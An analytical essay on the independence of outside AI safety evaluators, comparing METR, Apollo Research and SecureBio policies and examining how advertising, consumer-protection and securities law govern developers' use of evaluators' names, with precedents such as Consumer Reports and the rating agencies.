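No statute governs most evaluators' conflicts of interest, so they have written their own rules. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, is the closest they have to a common standard. It covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and sensitive information. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, helped to write AEF-1 and has explained how it applies each part.

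SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no funding from others, and it discloses which arrangement applies in each public report. It also discloses other relevant conflicts. It never accepts funding that depends on the results or lets a developer exercise organisational or financial control over its research. Kalkar and colleagues cite the standard's rule that people should recuse themselves if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in the company under evaluation. This works well for an engineer who kept her shares after leaving the developer, but it does not cover one who hopes to work there next year.

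SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove results to hide poor performance. SecureBio states whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

These promises cover the evaluator's own report but not publicity. Larkfield could keep all of them and still let its director praise Orrery 2 on stage. It could also publish a critical report, and the developer could quote the report's only favorable sentence on its home page.

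METR and Apollo Research have published their own policies, and the three organisations disagree most about fees. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should charge a fair market price, as in established industries, but it refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

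| | METR | Apollo Research | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | None | Fair market price | Costs only, or nothing |
| Other support from developers | Substantial free use of models | No grants or investments outside evaluation contracts | Any funding disclosed in reports |
| Pay that depends on results | Does not arise, as there are no fees | Refused | Refused |
| Staff with conflicts | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Stand aside if they have a financial interest | Discloses relevant conflicts |
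| Promotional use of its name | Not in its published summary | No specific rule; refuses work that would misrepresent its research | No specific rule; publishes its own reports to keep findings in context |

Each approach leaves some dependence. METR uses its free model access for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer could hurt METR by withdrawing that access, even if it had never paid METR. METR's donor rule excludes employees of the leading developers, but its supporters include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donations from individuals are a much weaker link than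 a contract with the developer, but METR's rule does not remove that link entirely.

Apollo's clients can see exactly what they are paying for, which is an advantage over free usage and gifts, but Apollo needs repeat business. SecureBio makes no profit on its assessments, although losing a client could still hurt it if the fees help to pay its staff. For an evaluator that can raise enough from donors, METR's ban on company money is the strongest of the three rules, if its reports also state what the free usage was worth.

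Two of the policies come close to covering promotion. Apollo does not accept work that would misrepresent its research, so it could refuse a contract that required it to approve a misleading slogan. But that policy is about which work Apollo accepts, and a slogan may appear long after the work ends. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement beside the company's "to avoid our findings being taken out of context". Readers who doubt a quotation can then check it, but many people who see the quotation will not.

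Enforcement is also weak. Each evaluator reports on its own compliance, and the main penalty for breaking a promise is embarrassment. Brundage and colleagues want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US audit firms.

An evaluator's promises also cannot determine what the developer will allow. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which sets out the arrangements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. These include protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cool-off periods. But in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the teams and choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones disclosed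 that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read its verdict with some care. Still, an evaluator that controls every word of its report is less autonomous than it appears if the developer can choose who writes it.

### New laws and the White House accord

In 2026 several US states began to put independence requirements into law, and the largest developers made a voluntary commitment to the White House. The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the state laws as of October 2026, which lists no advertising restrictions in any of them.

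| Measure | What it requires | Who runs it | Money or marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, law since July 2026 | Yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, by competent and "financially independent" auditors | No body is responsible for approving auditors | Money |
| California SB 813, law since September 2026 | Evaluators seeking official designation must show expertise, independence and documented methods; developers need not use them | Government Operations Agency | Independence in general, which could include marketing |
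| California AB 1405, law since September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Government Operations Agency | Neither |
| Connecticut HB 5222, law since May 2026 | A pilot with up to five approved evaluators, who assess AI systems against state standards | Department of Consumer Protection | Neither directly |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories bring in external evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions | European Commission, through the EU's AI Act | Evaluators' independence, not marketing |
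| White House accord, September 2026 | Independent assessment of safety controls | No enforcement mechanism | Neither |

The Illinois law will matter most to developers because it is the only state law in the table that requires them to hire an auditor. Its key phrase, "financially independent", could mean several things. On the narrowest reading, auditors could not own shares in the developer or take pay that depends on results. A stricter reading would limit how much of an auditor's income could come from one client. The strictest would forbid any payment from the developer, but then someone else would have to fund the audits.

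None of these readings covers unpaid promotion. Suppose Larkfield's director speaks without pay at the launch of Orrery 2 in 2027, and the developer hires Larkfield for its first Illinois audit in 2028. The speech created no financial tie, so Larkfield could pass the test even though its director has already taken a public position on the product.

California's law might cover this. An agency judging an evaluator's independence could ask about launch speeches and advertising as well as fees. But the law also creates a credential that evaluators and their clients will want to advertise. Many buyers would take "Verified by a state-designated organisation" to mean approval by the state of California. The agency could set terms for how evaluators and developers use the designation, as certification bodies do with their logos.

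Companies in Connecticut have a further reason to want a favourable finding, because they can use verification as supporting evidence in a civil case. The finding could therefore be worth far more than the fee, which would give developers more reason to choose a lenient evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would remove that choice by having an independently governed fund collect money from the companies, then choose and pay the evaluators.

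A bill introduced in Ohio would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if its independence became compromised, a condition broad enough to include a promotional relationship. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, licensed evaluators would assess very large developers twice a year. Neither bill was law when Kalkar and colleagues compiled their summary.

In Europe, the Code of Practice specifies when developers need independent assessments, according to Tech Policy Press. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, so the obligation has legal backing. The code covers who tests a model and what access they get. A developer could satisfy it and still exaggerate the evaluator's findings in an advertisement, which would fall under consumer law instead.

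The White House accord has the least detail on independence. OpenAI says it agreed under the accord "to independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, a Polish news report, the accord has no means of enforcing its commitments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi complains that OpenAI linked its November assessments to the accord without mentioning an earlier, stronger pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

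TVN24 lists six signatories to the accord, including Anthropic and Google. The accord has no enforcement, and Kalkar and colleagues describe the bodies that would set standards and accredit evaluators as still at an early stage. Any signatory could therefore announce an outside assessor without having to show how independent that assessor is.

### Accenture and the ban on selling other services

Evaluators' policies barely cover conflicts in which the assessor also does other business with the company it assesses. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company, is an example. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would test its models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years.

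Anthropic and Accenture were already partners in selling Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. Accenture promotes Anthropic's models to its clients, promising "faster deployment with less risk", and the two companies have launched a cybersecurity product together. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, the finding would undermine the sales pitch of its parent company, Accenture.

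More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter about embedded evaluators on the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal. According to The Straits Times, they wanted evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with developers, not to be owned or controlled by them, and not to receive pay that depends on findings. Accenture clearly fails the first condition, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it fails the other two.

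Fees alone don't capture Accenture's financial interest in Claude, because Accenture also earns money by helping other companies use the model, which depends on those companies trusting it. Accenture's revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would supply only about 0.3% of its income each year, far below the 10% or 15% limits common in auditing. By this measure, Accenture looks more independent than a small non-profit.

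Financial auditors have faced a stricter version of this rule since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work. The act bars an audit firm from selling certain services to companies it audits, including bookkeeping, financial system design, internal auditing and management functions. The auditor may provide other services, such as tax advice, only if the client's audit committee approves them first.

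The ban targets two of the threats in the accountants' code, self-review and self-interest. Kalkar and colleagues apply the same logic to AI, arguing that evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Goodfire's role at OpenAI is in tension with that principle. Goodfire's researchers will monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. This work is useful, but a company that helps fix a model shouldn't also certify that the fix succeeded.

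Accenture's position is different because much of its other business involves selling Anthropic's product to third parties. The Sarbanes-Oxley list would not obviously cover this, since it deals with services that an auditor sells to its client. A separate Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule would, because it treats accountants as no longer independent if they have a direct business relationship with an audit client, beyond providing professional services or buying the client's products as an ordinary customer.

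The SEC enforced an earlier version of this rule against Ernst & Young, which audited the software company PeopleSoft in the 1990s while its tax and consulting arms worked with PeopleSoft to develop and market products. In 2004 an SEC judge ordered the firm to give up about $1.7 million in audit fees and barred it from taking on new publicly traded audit clients for six months. Ernst & Young pointed out that the SEC had not claimed any error in the audits. A financial auditor can therefore lose its independence through a marketing partnership even when nobody shows that the partnership changed a finding.

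No such rule applies to Accenture, because it is not auditing Anthropic's accounts. There is also a reasonable case for using it, since few organisations can supply staff on this scale, and Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice, which most safety researchers do not. Anthropic says it remains responsible for its models' safety and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It told reporters that money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and it was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funding.

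Paying Accenture from a pooled fund would remove the fee but leave its partnership to sell Claude. Having Faculty lead the work may help, but the SEC's rule for financial auditors covers the whole firm, so auditors could not rely on that separation. Accenture could still produce accurate and useful tests, but by the standard that applies to accountants, neither company should call Accenture independent while it sells Claude, and every published finding should include a statement of the commercial relationship.

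## Checking what advertising and securities law requires

Conflict-of-interest rules restrict what an adviser may accept, but few cover publicity. Advertising law partly fills that gap. It applies mainly to the developer, whose staff write the marketing claim and choose where it appears, but an adviser who lends their name to a misleading claim can also be liable. If the developer sells shares to the public, securities law also requires it to get written consent from experts whose opinions it quotes.

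### The Endorsement Guides

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices in the US. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban, and its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), published in the Code of Federal Regulations, explain how it applies to endorsements. The Guides are not law themselves, so if a developer ignores them, the FTC still has to show that the advertisement broke section 5.

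Whether something counts as an endorsement depends on what consumers are likely to believe. An organisation's name or seal can be enough without a quotation, and the Guides treat a brand or a whole company as a "product", so praise for Orrery's maker counts as much as praise for Orrery. In one of the FTC's examples, a critic's film review becomes an endorsement only when the producer prints an excerpt in an advertisement. Similarly, Larkfield does not endorse Orrery by publishing a test report on its own website, but if the developer copies a sentence from that report onto Orrery's home page, the sentence becomes an endorsement and the developer is responsible for it.

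An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or findings. The advertiser can paraphrase the opinion but can't distort it by rewording it or taking it out of context. If Larkfield wrote that Orrery 2 refused every direct request for malicious code but complied with a third of the disguised ones, a banner quoting only the first half would be deceptive, even in Larkfield's exact words. An advertiser also can't use an endorser to make a claim that it could not lawfully make itself. The developer therefore needs evidence for "Orrery 2 is safe" whether its chief executive or Larkfield's director says it.

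An advertiser may keep using an expert's endorsement only while it has good reason to believe the expert still agrees with it. In the FTC's example, a paint manufacturer changes its formula and must ask the contractor who praised the old paint before using his words again. The Guides set no fixed interval for checking, but how often an advertiser should check depends partly on material changes to the product and new information about its performance. AI models change far more often than paint, so a developer that updates Orrery every two months would have to go back to Larkfield about as often, or tie the quotation to a version and date. The contractor's old social media post can stay up if its date is obvious, but the manufacturer must check with him before sharing it again. An undated quotation on a permanent "Trust and safety" page is therefore riskier than the same words in a dated launch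 announcement.

An expert who endorses a product in an advertisement must also have the relevant expertise, so a chemical engineer cannot endorse a car as an "engineer". They must have examined or tested the product as thoroughly as a similar expert would need to before reaching the same conclusion. A professor of machine learning who has seen the developer's slides about Orrery could not call it safe for suicidal teenagers, because she lacks the clinical expertise and has not examined the product. Calling Orrery "the safest" assistant would also require a comparison with its competitors.

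Experts can be personally liable for misleading endorsements. The FTC gives the example of a dermatologist, a paid adviser to a drug company, who posts that an acne treatment is "clinically proven" after receiving a study with serious flaws. She and the company are both liable because she should have noticed the flaws. If she had asked for the evidence and the company had shown her a sound study while hiding a larger, less favourable one, only the company would be liable for the claim. Developers control most of what their advisers see, so an adviser should ask in writing for all the relevant evidence and keep the reply.

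Readers assume that an organisation's endorsement is the considered judgement of a group, so the process behind it must be good enough for it to reflect the group's collective view. An expert organisation must also judge the product using people it recognises as experts, or standards it adopted earlier that suit products of that kind. If Larkfield's director praises Orrery 2 on stage without asking the colleagues who tested it, the developer cannot present her opinion as Larkfield's.

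Finally, the advertiser must disclose any material connection with the endorser that the audience would not expect. A connection is material if it could affect how much weight readers give the endorsement. Besides payment and family ties, the Guides list free products, early access and the possibility of being paid later, which are common benefits for AI evaluators. A developer that advertised METR's findings should therefore probably disclose METR's free use of its models, even though METR charges no fee.

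An evaluator's control over its own methods does not remove the duty to disclose funding. If a drug company pays much of the cost of a study, it must disclose the funding in its advertisements even if outside researchers designed and ran the study. The Guides give two examples of payments that need not be disclosed because consumers expect them. One is the reasonable fee a paper company pays for a certification seal. The other is a doctor's fee for appearing in a television commercial, but if the doctor owns part of the company, that must be disclosed because consumers do not expect it.

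A developer could argue that readers similarly expect it to pay its testers. That argument is weak for now, because evaluators' policies on fees differ so much that an ordinary reader cannot know what to expect. The developer would have to disclose shares or options in any case. The disclosure must be hard to miss, and online it must be unavoidable. A note behind a link labelled "more" would not meet that standard, nor would a list of fees on a separate page about the council.

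### Company-controlled bodies presented as independent

In 2024 the FTC added a binding rule, the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). Courts can impose civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation on companies that knowingly break it. Most of the rule concerns fake customer reviews, but one provision, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Company-controlled review websites or entities* (2024), prohibits a business from misrepresenting that an entity it controls "provides independent reviews or opinions" about a category of products that includes its own.

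A law firm's note, *Dissecting the New FTC Final Rule That Regulates Fake Reviews and More*, quotes a comment that the provision targets marketers who set up supposedly independent organisations to endorse their own products. The Guides give a similar example of a trampoline manufacturer that secretly runs an "independent" trampoline institute.

It is less clear whether the provision covers a developer's safety council. A company that appoints the members, sets the agenda and can dissolve the council arguably controls it. But most councils advise on one company's products and do not publish opinions about a whole category, such as chatbots. A strict reading of the rule would exclude them, though it would include a company-run "AI Safety Institute" that rated competing chatbots. A developer that wrongly called its council independent could still face a deception case under section 5.

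### Testing one line of advertising

Suppose Orrery's developer puts "Reviewed by our independent safety council" above the sign-up button. The developer appoints the council's eight members for a year and pays them $30,000 each. In March, five of them attended a 40-minute presentation about tests of Orrery 2. Three thought the safeguards were adequate, one asked for more testing with teenagers, and one said nothing. In June, Orrery 3 replaced Orrery 2.

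| Rule | What would have to be true | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Honest opinion, fairly presented | The council holds the favourable view that readers will infer from "reviewed" | Three members do, and the line hides a request for more testing |
| Continued belief | The council holds that view about the model now on sale | Nobody has asked it about Orrery 3 |
| Expert examination | Members with the right expertise examined the product or the evidence thoroughly | They watched a presentation |
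| Collective judgement | A suitable process produced the council's view | The council never voted |
| Material connections | The page discloses the fees beside the line, unless readers would expect them | The page is silent, and "independent" suggests there are none |
| 2024 rule on controlled bodies | The council is independent, or falls outside the rule | The developer may control it, but it reviews only one company's products |

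The line fails every test in the Guides, although the word "reviewed" is literally true. An accurate version would be "In March, five members of our paid advisory council discussed our tests of Orrery 2, and one asked for more testing with teenagers." That sentence is unlikely to attract customers, but a developer that wants to make a stronger claim must first have its council do more thorough work.

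"Reviewed by METR" would be just as deceptive in an advertisement for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion".

### Claims of approval in the EU and UK

An annex to the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator does not have to show that a particular claim would have influenced anyone. The list bans companies from displaying a trust mark without authorisation, from claiming that a public or private body has approved or endorsed a product when it has not, and from claiming an approval while breaking its terms.

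"Approved by Larkfield" clearly falls under the ban if Larkfield approved nothing. "Reviewed by Larkfield" does not expressly claim approval, so a regulator would probably have to use the directive's general rules on misleading practices and show that the wording was likely to affect consumers' decisions. Because the ban also refers to the terms of an approval, breaking a written agreement can have consequences beyond contract law. If the agreement lets the developer use Larkfield's seal only for Orrery 2, putting it on Orrery 3 could be an unfair practice as well as a breach of contract.

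An amendment that has applied since September 2026 also bans "sustainability labels" unless they are based on a certification scheme or set up by a public authority. The definition covers labels about a product's social characteristics as well as its environmental ones. A home-made "responsible AI" badge might therefore count as one, but this reading is untested, and the law was written mainly to stop greenwashing.

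The UK has kept similar bans since leaving the EU. They are now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. The UK's advertising code separately requires marketers to hold evidence that a testimonial is genuine.

Both lists protect only consumers, so a hospital or bank that sees an adviser's name in a sales deck has to rely on the separate rules on misleading advertising to businesses, or on the law of contract and misrepresentation.

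### What the named person can do

Regulators choose which cases to pursue, so an adviser whose name is used without permission may have to sue. In the US, the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, allows claims for false endorsement when a company's use of a person's name is likely to confuse people about whether that person sponsors or approves of a product. Such claims suit people whose names have commercial value. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected claims by a group of models whose pictures strip clubs had used in advertisements, largely because the models had not shown that the public would recognise them. A toxicologist known to 200 colleagues could have the same difficulty, although she might argue that those colleagues are the relevant audience.

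State laws on privacy and publicity are often more useful to people who are not famous. New York bans the use of a living person's name or picture in advertising without written consent, and the person can seek an injunction and damages. In California, anyone whose name a company knowingly uses this way can claim at least $750, plus the company's profits from the use. California also makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, so a weak claim can be expensive.

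Larkfield could not use these state laws, because they protect people, not organisations. It would have to rely on trademark law, which generally lets others use a name to make a truthful statement. The publisher of *Consumer Reports* had a similar problem when a vacuum cleaner company quoted its praise. A developer may therefore be free to print "Larkfield tested Orrery 2 in March" over Larkfield's objection, as long as the advertisement does not suggest approval.

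English law has no general right of publicity, but a well-known person can sue for "passing off" if an advertisement falsely implies their endorsement. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won £25,000 from a radio station that had altered a photograph to make him appear to be listening to the station.

All of these claims depend on lack of consent. An adviser who joins a council may have signed a form allowing the developer to use their name "for promotional purposes", which would defeat most of the claims.

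### Written consent in a share prospectus

Before a company sells shares to the US public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC that includes the prospectus for investors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Consents required in special cases*, known as Rule 436, requires the company to file an expert's written consent if the statement quotes or summarises the expert's report and attributes it to them. The company must also file experts' consent if it says they reviewed some information and presents that information on their authority. Evaluators can refuse consent whether or not they were paid.

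Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue a consenting expert if the expert's part of the document was materially misleading. The expert must then prove that they investigated properly and had good reason to believe what they wrote. *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB*, a letter from the attorney general of Massachusetts (Coakley, 2011), quotes a 1933 congressional report that describes this as "a duty of competence as well as innocence".

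The company's choice of words largely determines whether it needs consent:

- "Larkfield tested Orrery 2 in March" probably does not require it, because the sentence contains none of Larkfield's findings.
- "Larkfield concluded that Orrery 2 poses a low risk" summarises Larkfield's opinion as Larkfield's, so it requires consent if Larkfield counts as an expert.
- "We concluded that Orrery 2 poses a low risk, after considering an outside assessment" makes the opinion the company's own and probably does not require consent.

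The last example applies SEC staff guidance, reproduced by the accounting firm PwC, about companies that consider a valuation expert's report but present the figures as their own. This approach suits developers because mentioning outside work reassures investors, even though they cannot hold the outsider liable. The evaluator also cannot withhold consent under Rule 436.

An AI evaluator may or may not count as an "expert". The act mentions accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him". AI evaluation has no licence or professional body, but a company that quotes an evaluator to reassure investors is relying on the evaluator's authority, so a cautious company would get its consent.

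If an expert's material needs consent, the company must file that consent even when the registration statement only incorporates the material by reference, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Consent to use of material incorporated by reference*. The company can ask the SEC to waive consent, but only with sworn evidence that getting it is impracticable or would cause undue hardship, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Application to dispense with consent* (1947). An evaluator's refusal to accept liability would be a poor reason to waive consent.

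These rules cover public offerings. A pitch to venture capital investors in a private funding round doesn't need expert consent, but securities fraud law still applies.

### When the rating agencies refused

Outside assessors may withhold consent when giving it would expose them to this liability, as credit rating agencies did in 2010. From 1982, an SEC exemption had let companies print the main agencies' ratings in a prospectus without their consent. The Dodd-Frank Act ended this exemption on 22 July 2010. Moody's, Standard & Poor's, Fitch and DBRS all announced that they would not consent.

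The refusal caused an immediate problem for bonds backed by car loans, mortgages and other debts. SEC rules required the prospectus for such a bond to disclose any rating that the sale depended on, and a company could no longer do this without the rating agency's consent. According to Coakley, every public offering of these bonds stopped for a day. *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*, in American Banker, reports that Ford's finance company had to halt a sale of car-loan bonds.

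SEC staff gave way that evening, telling Ford's finance company that for six months they would not recommend action against issuers who left the ratings out. In November the staff extended this relief "pending further notice", noting that the agencies still refused (SEC, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC*, 2010). It was still in place more than eleven years later, when ten organisations and individuals asked the SEC to withdraw it (Americans for Financial Reform, *Letters to Regulators*, 2022).

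The agencies had a serious argument. Two lawyers advising Moody's, Laurence Tribe and Thomas Goldstein, warned of "crushing liability" in lawsuits where an agency would have to prove it had taken care. Coakley replied that industry had made similar complaints about section 11 since the 1930s, and that it produced no substantial recovery in its first 30 years. She thought the SEC should have given the market time to price the new liability, or admitted new agencies willing to accept it.

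AI evaluators would have even more reason to refuse, since they are much smaller and their methods are newer. Their refusal would also cause less disruption, because no SEC rule requires a developer to publish an outside safety assessment in its prospectus, so the sale would go ahead without it. Refusing would protect the evaluator but leave investors with only the company's account.

### Outside evaluators and Anthropic's flotation

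Anthropic relied publicly on outside evaluators just before it went public. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. To count as independent, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

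Eleven days later, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The cover mentions no outside evaluator and describes only the Long-Term Benefit Trust as independent. This is Anthropic's own description of its governance, so it needs no expert's consent. The cover also carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved the shares or checked the prospectus and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence, but no similar warning protects a private evaluator's name.

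Zvi reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will go ahead with embedded evaluators whatever its competitors do, but will not slow its development alone. Stating that plan is a factual mention and should not require consent. A summary of METR's findings, presented as METR's, probably would. Investors can check this in any registration statement by looking at the "Experts" section and the consents filed as Exhibit 23. An evaluator that appears in neither has not accepted an expert's liability, however often the prospectus mentions it. It is best to check the final version, because Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amended filing added new text on AI safety.

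The size of the offering shows why an evaluator should be wary of consenting. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold about 1.13 billion shares at $83 each, raising $93.5 billion, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). If a misleading safety assessment in the prospectus had later caused the shares to fall 10% below that price, investors would have lost more than $9 billion. METR has a few dozen staff and is funded by donations.

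Securities law can also apply to statements outside the prospectus. Two weeks before trading began, METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had supplied the data and redacted parts of the report. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Under SEC guidance (2021), a third party's information can count as the company's if the company helped prepare it or endorsed it, even implicitly. Whether Anthropic did either is debatable, because METR did its own analysis and the finding was hardly promotional. A company preparing to sell shares should still get legal advice before praising an evaluator's report.

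### Which rules regulators have enforced

Regulators have acted against several AI companies over safety or accuracy claims, mainly about what their products could do. In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools and stadiums, of exaggerating the scanners' ability to detect weapons. The same year, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a very low error rate for a system that summarises hospital patients' records. Investigators could compare these specific claims with evidence, whereas a claim such as "Developed with leading safety experts" is much harder to prove false.

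The FTC's 2025 action against accessiBe, which sold an AI tool for making websites accessible to disabled people, is the closest case to the misuse of an adviser's name. The agency disputed what the tool could do and alleged that the company had presented articles and reviews as independent without disclosing its links to the reviewers. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million. The reviewers were not safety advisers, but the same reasoning would apply to a paid council member whom a developer presents as impartial.

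The FTC has started issuing warnings under its 2024 rule. Its *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), dated 22 December, tells companies not to misrepresent a body they control as a source of independent opinions. That month, however, the agency cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake reviews, after the government called for fewer restrictions on AI. Developers can expect the FTC to pursue plain deception, but it probably won't test the limits of the rule on a safety council. The agency has no authority over most non-profits, so it could act against a developer that misused METR's name but probably not against METR for lending it.

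The SEC has punished companies for overstating their use of AI. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over such claims. There is no well-known case in which a regulator or court has applied Rule 436, the European bans on false approval claims or the publicity laws to an AI developer's use of a safety adviser's name. This may be partly because most of these rules apply only after an adviser objects, and an adviser who hopes to test the next model has little incentive to object. Investors don't have that reason to stay silent, and they can sue under section 11 without waiting for the SEC.

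## Choosing a policy on the use of names

An evaluator may have no legal way to stop a developer from mentioning its work truthfully, so it should decide what it will permit before a developer asks. Magazines, dentists, doctors and dietitians have faced this choice. Some refused every commercial use of their names, some licensed a logo to products that had passed a test, and others sold the use of their name to a single company. Their experience is a better guide than that of AI evaluators, because few AI evaluators have published a rule on promotion.

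### Refusing all commercial use

Consumer Reports, an American magazine founded in 1936 that tests household products, refused commercial use of its name and ratings for about 80 years. Its publisher, Consumers Union, took no advertising or free samples and warned in every issue that nobody could use its ratings to sell anything. In 1999 Harry Snyder, one of its senior staff, said of its name that "we don't authorize anyone to use it and we don't sell it" (Los Angeles Times, *Officials Urge Limits on Use of Nonprofit Logos*).

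The policy did not stop companies from quoting Consumer Reports. In July 1983 the magazine compared 18 lightweight vacuum cleaners and rated the Regina Powerteam best, though it rated Regina's three other models from fair to poor. Regina asked to quote the review, Consumers Union refused, and Regina ran a television commercial anyway. The announcer quoted the magazine's view that the Powerteam was "an adequate substitute for a full-sized vacuum", while the screen displayed a disclaimer that Consumer Reports was not affiliated with Regina and did not endorse products.

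Consumers Union sued within days and won an injunction, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted it that November. The court explained why in *Consumers Union of United States, Inc. v. General Signal Corp* (1984). Copyright does not protect facts such as test results, and even a second Regina commercial, which quoted the magazine several times, copied only 29 words from a 2,100-word article. Consumers Union's only evidence that viewers were confused was a statement by its own executive director. The judges also reasoned that Regina would not have wanted to quote the magazine if viewers thought the company had paid for the praise. This argument overlooks viewers who do not think about payment and assume that the magazine approves of the advertisement.

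One judge, James Oakes (1984), thought the full court should rehear *Consumers Union of United States Inc v. General Signal Corp*. He objected that no court had previously let a manufacturer advertise with the copyrighted findings of a publication that depended on selling them for its income.

Consumers Union then obtained the evidence it had lacked. A research company showed people the commercials, including the disclaimer, and *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. New Regina Corp* (Southern District of New York, 1987) reports the results. In one survey, 27% of those who saw the first commercial and 45% of those who saw the second thought the magazine had authorised the use of its name. About 9% of each group knew that it had not, and the rest could not tell. Across two surveys, between 9% and 25% thought Regina had paid for the name. Consumers Union commissioned the surveys for its lawsuit, and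 direct questions can prompt a "yes" from people who had not thought about the matter. Still, the judge found the results strong enough to refuse to rule for Regina without a trial.

New York had also changed its law by then. Since 1986, advertisers have needed written consent from a non-profit that publishes product tests to use its name. A non-profit AI evaluator might be able to use this law, but a commercial firm like Larkfield could not.

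Earlier lawsuits had gone no better for Consumers Union. A court declined to stop the refrigerator maker Amana from using a brochure that quoted a favourable 1968 rating and left out an unfavourable 1973 article. But the judges in the Regina case noted that the magazine's reputation seemed to have grown despite such uses. The ban could not stop manufacturers from using Consumers Union's name, but it let the organisation truthfully tell readers that no manufacturer had ever paid to do so.

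### Licensing a mark after the test

Consumer Reports decided that it could sell the use of its name without losing trust. Around 2016 it began to let companies reproduce whole articles on their websites, including the magazine's criticisms and its ratings of competitors, according to Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024). It still did not sell short quotations. In 2020 it tested a logo, "CR Recommended", that companies could use in advertising.

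Consumer Reports (2021) launched the scheme fully the following year. A manufacturer can license the logo only after the magazine has rated the product. Shoppers who click the logo or scan its code see a summary of the product's strengths and weaknesses. Consumer Reports monitors how companies use the logo and can revoke the recommendation if a product becomes unsafe or performs badly.

YGS, which sells the licences, lists the trial prices in *License the CR Recommended Mark*. For six months, a manufacturer paid $7,500 per model to use the logo on its own websites, or $10,000 per model to use it on retailers' websites or in shop displays. Consumer Reports declined to tell Retail Brew what it charges now.

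Some companies ask to show only the positive points, and a marketing director at the appliance maker LG said the requirement to show faults made it harder to persuade his bosses to approve the licence. But the scheme has survived, and more than half of the brands have renewed every year. LG's website displayed 29 recommended appliances in 2024. A company will pay to publish criticism of its product if the rating is still better than its competitors'.

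Consumer Reports' old ban still applies to companies without a licence, except that its *No Commercial Use Policy* lets them link to its free, recent articles in neutral words such as "See what Consumer Reports says about ______."

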